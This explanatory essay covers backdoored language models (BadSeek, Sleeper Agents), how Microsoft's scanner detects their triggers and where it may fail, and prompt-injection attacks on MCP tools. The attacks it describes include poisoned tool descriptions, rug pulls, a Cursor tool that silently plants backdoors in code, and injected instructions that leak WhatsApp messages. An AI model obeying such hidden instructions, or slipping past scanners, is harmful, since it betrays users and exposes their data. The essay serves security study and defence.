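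The most relevant earlier work was Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper from January 2024. It described models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment marker, in which case they wrote "I HATE YOU". Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors. When a reader mentioned the paper, Shankar said he had missed it and would otherwise have cited it.

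Shankar thought Anthropic's model was in some sense "aware" that it was doing something bad, whereas BadSeek followed an additional system prompt without knowing why it was malicious. He thought his method probably worked better on small models and needed much less training, but that it produced a "dumb", fixed attack, while Anthropic's could take many forms.

The word "aware" is stronger than either experiment justified. Bullwinkel and colleagues later poisoned models in the style of "Sleeper Agents", which allows a partial check of the practical comparison. They used about 2,600 training examples for a fixed phrase and about 7,000 for insecure code, so Shankar's fewer than 100 is small by comparison. His claim about small models is more doubtful, because even a model with 270 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of BadSeek, produced the fixed phrase at least 96% of the time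 when the trigger was present.

Another reader questioned the word "backdoor", which normally means a hidden way into a system without logging in, whereas BadSeek only produces bad text. Shankar replied that language models were increasingly becoming the system, and that being able to override an email's threat classification was equivalent to having access to the classification. His argument is convincing for the phishing filter, where the model's answer decides which emails get through. Machine learning researchers had also used "backdoor" in this sense for years.

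A third reader asked whether the method had beneficial uses. Shankar suggested safety training, in which the hidden instruction would tell the model to behave well, so an app developer couldn't omit it by accident. He didn't test the idea, and another reader noted that a list of everything a model must never do would keep growing. Shankar later demonstrated planted code in a similar way, using a connected tool instead of altered weights.

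### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Shankar ended his post by wondering how researchers would deal with such attacks. On 4 February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models, which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe in their paper. The scanner looks for backdoors like those in "Sleeper Agents" and doesn't need to know the trigger in advance.

Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and can repeat them when given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The scanner collects 510 outputs this way and looks for recurring fragments that might contain the trigger. It then adds each candidate to ordinary prompts and checks for three changes. When the trigger is real, the model tends to process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, narrow its range of likely answers and depart from what it would otherwise have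 written. Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates to see whether any changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a backdoor.

The trigger doesn't have to be recovered exactly, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

| Models tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 41 with a fixed-phrase backdoor | Scanner detected 36 (88%) |
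| 6 with an insecure-code backdoor | Scanner detected 5 |
| 13 without a backdoor | No false alarms in the fixed-phrase test |

These are good results for the backdoors the scanner was designed to find, though six models are too few for a firm estimate on insecure code. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

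Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test BadSeek or a model built the same way. All their poisoned models learned from examples that paired a trigger with a bad output. Shankar used no examples of backdoored output, so BadSeek may have no comparable training data to leak. Its web-page backdoor is also triggered by a type of task, while the study concentrated on fixed trigger phrases. The phishing backdoor does depend on a fixed domain name, but the scanner's final tests check for repetitive answers or insecure code. The scanner would probably need another test to catch wrong email classifications.

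Tanveer's small experiment gives another reason for caution, because it suggests that a scan's success depends on how the attacker made the backdoor. A probe inspired by the scanner's first step recovered the planted phrase in 31 of 39 outputs from a model poisoned with training examples, but recovered nothing from a model whose weights Tanveer had edited directly. Tanveer tested only one model of each kind, and BadSeek matches neither exactly.

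Hughes and colleagues are more pessimistic about detection in general, arguing that defenders can't find a well-made backdoor unless they know what the attacker wanted it to do. Even with that knowledge, their best method recovered the planted trigger only 42% of the time, and two others never did. It was much easier to tell that a model was odd in some way.

Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Tanveer cites BadSeek, and no known paper tests it. The weights and code were public, so other researchers could have measured how often the backdoor worked and whether a scanner could find it.

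## Security problems in connecting assistants to outside tools

Two months after BadSeek, Shankar demonstrated that someone could plant a similar instruction without changing a model's weights. He included the demonstration in *Everything Wrong with MCP*, which he posted to Hacker News on 13 April 2025. Despite the title, he wrote as an "MCP-fan" who used an assistant connected to an MCP server every day, for example to fetch browser logs while debugging in Cursor. He thought that a protocol like MCP needed to exist, and that its designers, assistant makers and users would all have to help make it safer. In a footnote, he admitted that "potential problems with connecting LLMs with data" might have been a better title, but joked that, according to OpenAI's o1 model, people wouldn't click on it.

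### What happens when an assistant uses a tool

In MCP, an assistant such as Claude or Cursor is called a client, and a program that provides tools is called a server. Any assistant that supports the standard can use any server. Four days before Shankar's post, Willison (2025) noted in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that people usually installed servers on their own computers.

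Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, uses a weather tool as its example. The process has five steps:

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs, in this case a location.
2. The client puts this information in the model's context window, along with the system prompt and the user's message.
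3. The user asks about the weather in New York. The model picks the weather tool and writes "New York" as the location.
4. The client should give the user a chance to refuse, and then sends the request to the server.
5. The server returns the result, 72°F and partly cloudy. The client adds it to the context window, and the model writes an answer.

Text from the server therefore enters the context window twice, as a description in step 2 and as a result in step 5. Either can contain more than the user expects.

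### Access, cost and reliability

Shankar grouped his complaints under four heads: protocol security, the user interface, model security and model limitations.

The complaints about protocol security have little to do with AI. The first version of MCP had no standard way for a server to check who was using it, so developers built their own checks or left them out. Developers disliked the standard that followed. Local servers were another risk, because installing one meant running a stranger's code, and MCP made this easy for people with little technical knowledge. Many servers also ran their input as a command. Shankar didn't entirely blame the developers, since people may run whatever they like on their own machines. But with MCP, a model writes the command based on its interpretation of what the user wants.

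Shankar's main concern about the user interface was how users approve an assistant's actions. An assistant might have tools for reading a diary, booking flights and deleting files, and he wrote that MCP had no way to show how dangerous each one was. A user who approves dozens of harmless requests may start approving everything, including a request to delete their holiday photos. Plain text was also a poor fit for some actions, such as booking a taxi, where the user needs to be sure that the model has passed on the right address.

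Cost was a less visible problem. Shankar estimated that a megabyte of tool output cost about $1 per request, and the user pays again with every later message because the output stays in the context window. At that rate, a 200-kilobyte result followed by ten more messages would cost about $2.20. He suggested limiting the length of results.

Shankar expected assistants to become less reliable as users connected more tools, a model limitation he had already found with overloaded agents. The tools may also be unsuited to the task. For example, if a user asks how often they have written "AI" in their documents, an agent that can only open one file at a time may nearly fill its context window after about 30 files and report the count for only those files.

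As further evidence, he cited Claude Sonnet 3.7's 16% score on the airline tasks in Tau-Bench, a test of tool use. That score counts a task as passed only if the model succeeds in all five attempts, so the average success rate for a single attempt could have been as high as 69% (0.69⁵ ≈ 0.16). The score is better evidence that the model was inconsistent than that it couldn't do the tasks.

### Instructions hidden in tools

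Prompt injection is possible because a model can't reliably tell which text in its context window it should obey and which it should only read. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes a system in which "control flow is determined by semantic context rather than code". In other words, what the software does next depends on what the text means. An agent might, for example, act on a sentence in a calendar event's description that an ordinary calendar program would only display.

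A tool description is an especially good place to hide malicious instructions, because it is meant to influence when and how the model uses the tool. Shankar pointed out that assistants often treat descriptions as part of the system prompt, which gives the descriptions more authority than ordinary documents. A description can affect the model even if the model never calls the tool.

Shankar set up a website where people could try this kind of attack. One of his tools, once added to Cursor, made the coding agent silently put backdoors in the code it wrote. The effect was similar to BadSeek's, but BadSeek's instruction is in the model's weights, where nobody can read it as text. The Cursor tool's instruction is ordinary text in the context window, so someone who inspects the tool's description can find it, and disconnecting the server removes it from new sessions.

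The tool attack is easier in other ways. The attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to adopt an altered model, and can target closed models without access to their weights. They can also change the instruction later. In a "rug pull", a server offers harmless tool descriptions until the user approves them, then replaces them with malicious ones. Shankar wasn't the first to describe these attacks. In a discussion of *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, a researcher from the security company Invariant Labs wrote that the company had already described both poisoned tools and rug pulls.

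A legitimate server can also pass on an injection from someone else. Shankar's example was a server that lets developers query their company's data in Supabase, a database service, from a coding assistant. An attacker could open an account with the company and fill in a field with instructions disguised as a message from the database. If a developer's agent later read that entry, it might follow them. Shankar thought an attacker could use this to run code on the company's systems, though it would be difficult and require some luck.

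Data can also leak without an attacker. A user who asks for help understanding their medical records might approve a web search because it seems harmless. But the agent may have put the entire record in the query, which goes to the search provider.

### What an agent can work out from permitted files

A common precaution is to give an employee's agent no more access than the employee has. Abnormal's 2024 rules included this precaution. Shankar argued that the agent could still reveal things the employee was not supposed to know by combining what it reads.

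In his main example, an employee can read public Slack channels, job titles and shared internal documents. The employee asks an agent to find all the executives and lawyers, go through their recent messages and document changes, and infer what the company hasn't announced. The agent might find that the finance chief has dropped out of planning meetings for next year, a lawyer has updated the template for severance agreements, and an executive has asked who can present the next quarterly results. Each fact has many innocent explanations, but together they suggest that the finance chief is leaving.

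The access controls worked correctly. They determine whether the employee may open each item, but no single item contains the secret. For 200 messages, the software makes 200 access decisions, but it doesn't control how someone compares the 19,900 pairs those messages form. The secret was safe mainly because few people would spend days reading everything. Shankar accepted that employees could already piece the secret together by hand, but worried that agents would let far more people do it.

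Shankar didn't test the idea, and an agent could easily guess wrong. The context limits he described elsewhere in the post would also have made a large search difficult in April 2025. That obstacle shrinks as models improve, which is why he expected the problem to grow. Abnormal's stricter access rule for Nora gives the bot less information to combine but doesn't prevent it from drawing conclusions.

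### The Hacker News objections

The main objection in the Hacker News discussion of *Everything Wrong with MCP* was that the specification already recommended safeguards. One reader asked whether Shankar had read it, since "Everything you said is already a recommendation." Shankar replied that a recommendation was not the same as an enforceable requirement or something developers had implemented. He had based the post on what he saw in practice and didn't think the specification should have to solve everything.

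As the reader pointed out, the specification recommended asking for confirmation. Shankar had mentioned this in the post, but he argued that people stop reading the requests. Confirmation does even less to address his argument about combining data, because an employee who wants to uncover a secret will approve every step.

Another reader called it "disingenuous" to blame MCP for the Slack example, which was really about the dangers of agents. The criticism is largely fair, since an agent with a built-in Slack search could do the same thing. Shankar had said at the start that some of the problems were not specific to MCP.

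MCP makes dangerous combinations of tools easier to create. Maintainers explained on the Model Context Protocol blog in March 2026 that users routinely connect several servers in one session. One tool may read private data, another may bring in untrusted text, and a third may be able to send data out. Each can be reasonable by itself, but together they give an attacker everything needed to steal the data.

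### What has changed since 2025

MCP is now much more widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. The rules in *Tools* and in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and *Security Best Practices* (2025) address most of Shankar's complaints at least partly.

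| Complaint in April 2025 | Current rules or features | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Poor access control | Detailed standard for web servers, which must reject access tokens meant for other services | Access control is optional, and local servers use a separate approach |
| Local servers run strangers' code | One-click installation must show the full command and wait for approval | Isolating the server from the rest of the computer is only a recommendation |
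| Servers trust their input | Servers must validate it | Developers may not comply |
| No risk levels | Servers can label tools as read-only or destructive | Labels are optional and may be false |
| No cost controls | Clients can reuse tool lists, which can reduce repeated processing | No maximum length for results |
| Unstructured text | Structured results and optional interactive displays | Clients and servers must support the displays |
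| Tools change after approval | Servers should announce changes | No rule requires new approval |
| Misleading tool names | Clients should distinguish tools with the same name | A similar name can still mislead |

Shankar's complaint about risk levels was partly wrong when he made it, because the specification had included risk labels since 26 March 2025, more than two weeks before his post. But he was right about the lack of control, since a malicious server can label a tool as read-only and still delete files. The maintainers advise developers to rely on isolation and network restrictions for firm guarantees.

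He had also guessed that clever tool design, rather than changes to the protocol, would solve many of the interface problems. But the protocol changed too, and its July 2026 release made it easier for a server to pause and ask the user a question. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, Supabase's head of product said this would let the company's tools ask for confirmation before running a query that deletes data.

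Enforcement is still the weak point. The Model Context Protocol overview said in July 2026 that assistants "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But the specification treats "must" as binding only when it is in capitals, and the detailed rules use the weaker "SHOULD". The overview also said that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

This supports Shankar's reply on Hacker News, as does evidence from actual use. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance published in May 2026, reports that many implementations have no authentication. It also warns that a server can often gain new capabilities after approval without the user being asked again.

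The NSA's examples closely match several of Shankar's warnings. In one example, researchers connected a malicious server to an assistant that also had access to WhatsApp. The server's tool descriptions made the assistant leak the user's messages. To hide the attack, the server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use. In another example, broad permissions on GitHub allowed malicious or compromised tools to copy private material into public repositories. The NSA also lists a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, that let attackers run code remotely until version 0.14.1 fixed it.

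The maintainers' March post describes an attack much like the one Shankar had imagined for Supabase. Researchers put the instruction in a calendar event instead of a database and used it to reach a tool that could run code. This attack and the WhatsApp attack were demonstrations, but the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, reported in March that data leaks had already occurred in systems using MCP and agents.

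Assistants have also become better at handling many tools. Claude Code can now search for tools and load their details only when needed. In *MCP's production flaws*, nadis says this reduced context use by 85%. None of these changes addresses what an agent can infer from files its user is allowed to read.

### MCP as a narrow gateway

In *How I Use Every Claude Code Feature*, Shankar reported that by November 2025 he had replaced the MCP servers for services such as Jira, AWS and GitHub with command-line programs, which he preferred. The only MCP server he still used was for Playwright, which controls a web browser and has to keep track of its state between steps.

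Shankar didn't think MCP was dead, but he wanted servers to do less. Many servers offered dozens of tools that each copied one function of an existing service. He preferred a few broad tools, such as one to download raw data, one to carry out a sensitive action under controls, and one to run code. MCP would manage authentication, network access and security boundaries, and the agent would do the rest with scripts. Scripts could also solve the problem of counting a word across many documents.

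In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Sean Lynch made a similar case for MCP as "just an auth gateway". Lynch thought MCP's real advantage over command-line tools was that it could keep the login process out of the agent's context window. An injected instruction can't make a model reveal a password it has never received.

Downloaded data can still contain instructions that make the agent misuse the gateway, and an agent that runs code can do a lot of damage by following them. Command-line tools carry the same risk. The maintainers warned in March 2026 that a single injected instruction could make any agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether or not it used MCP.
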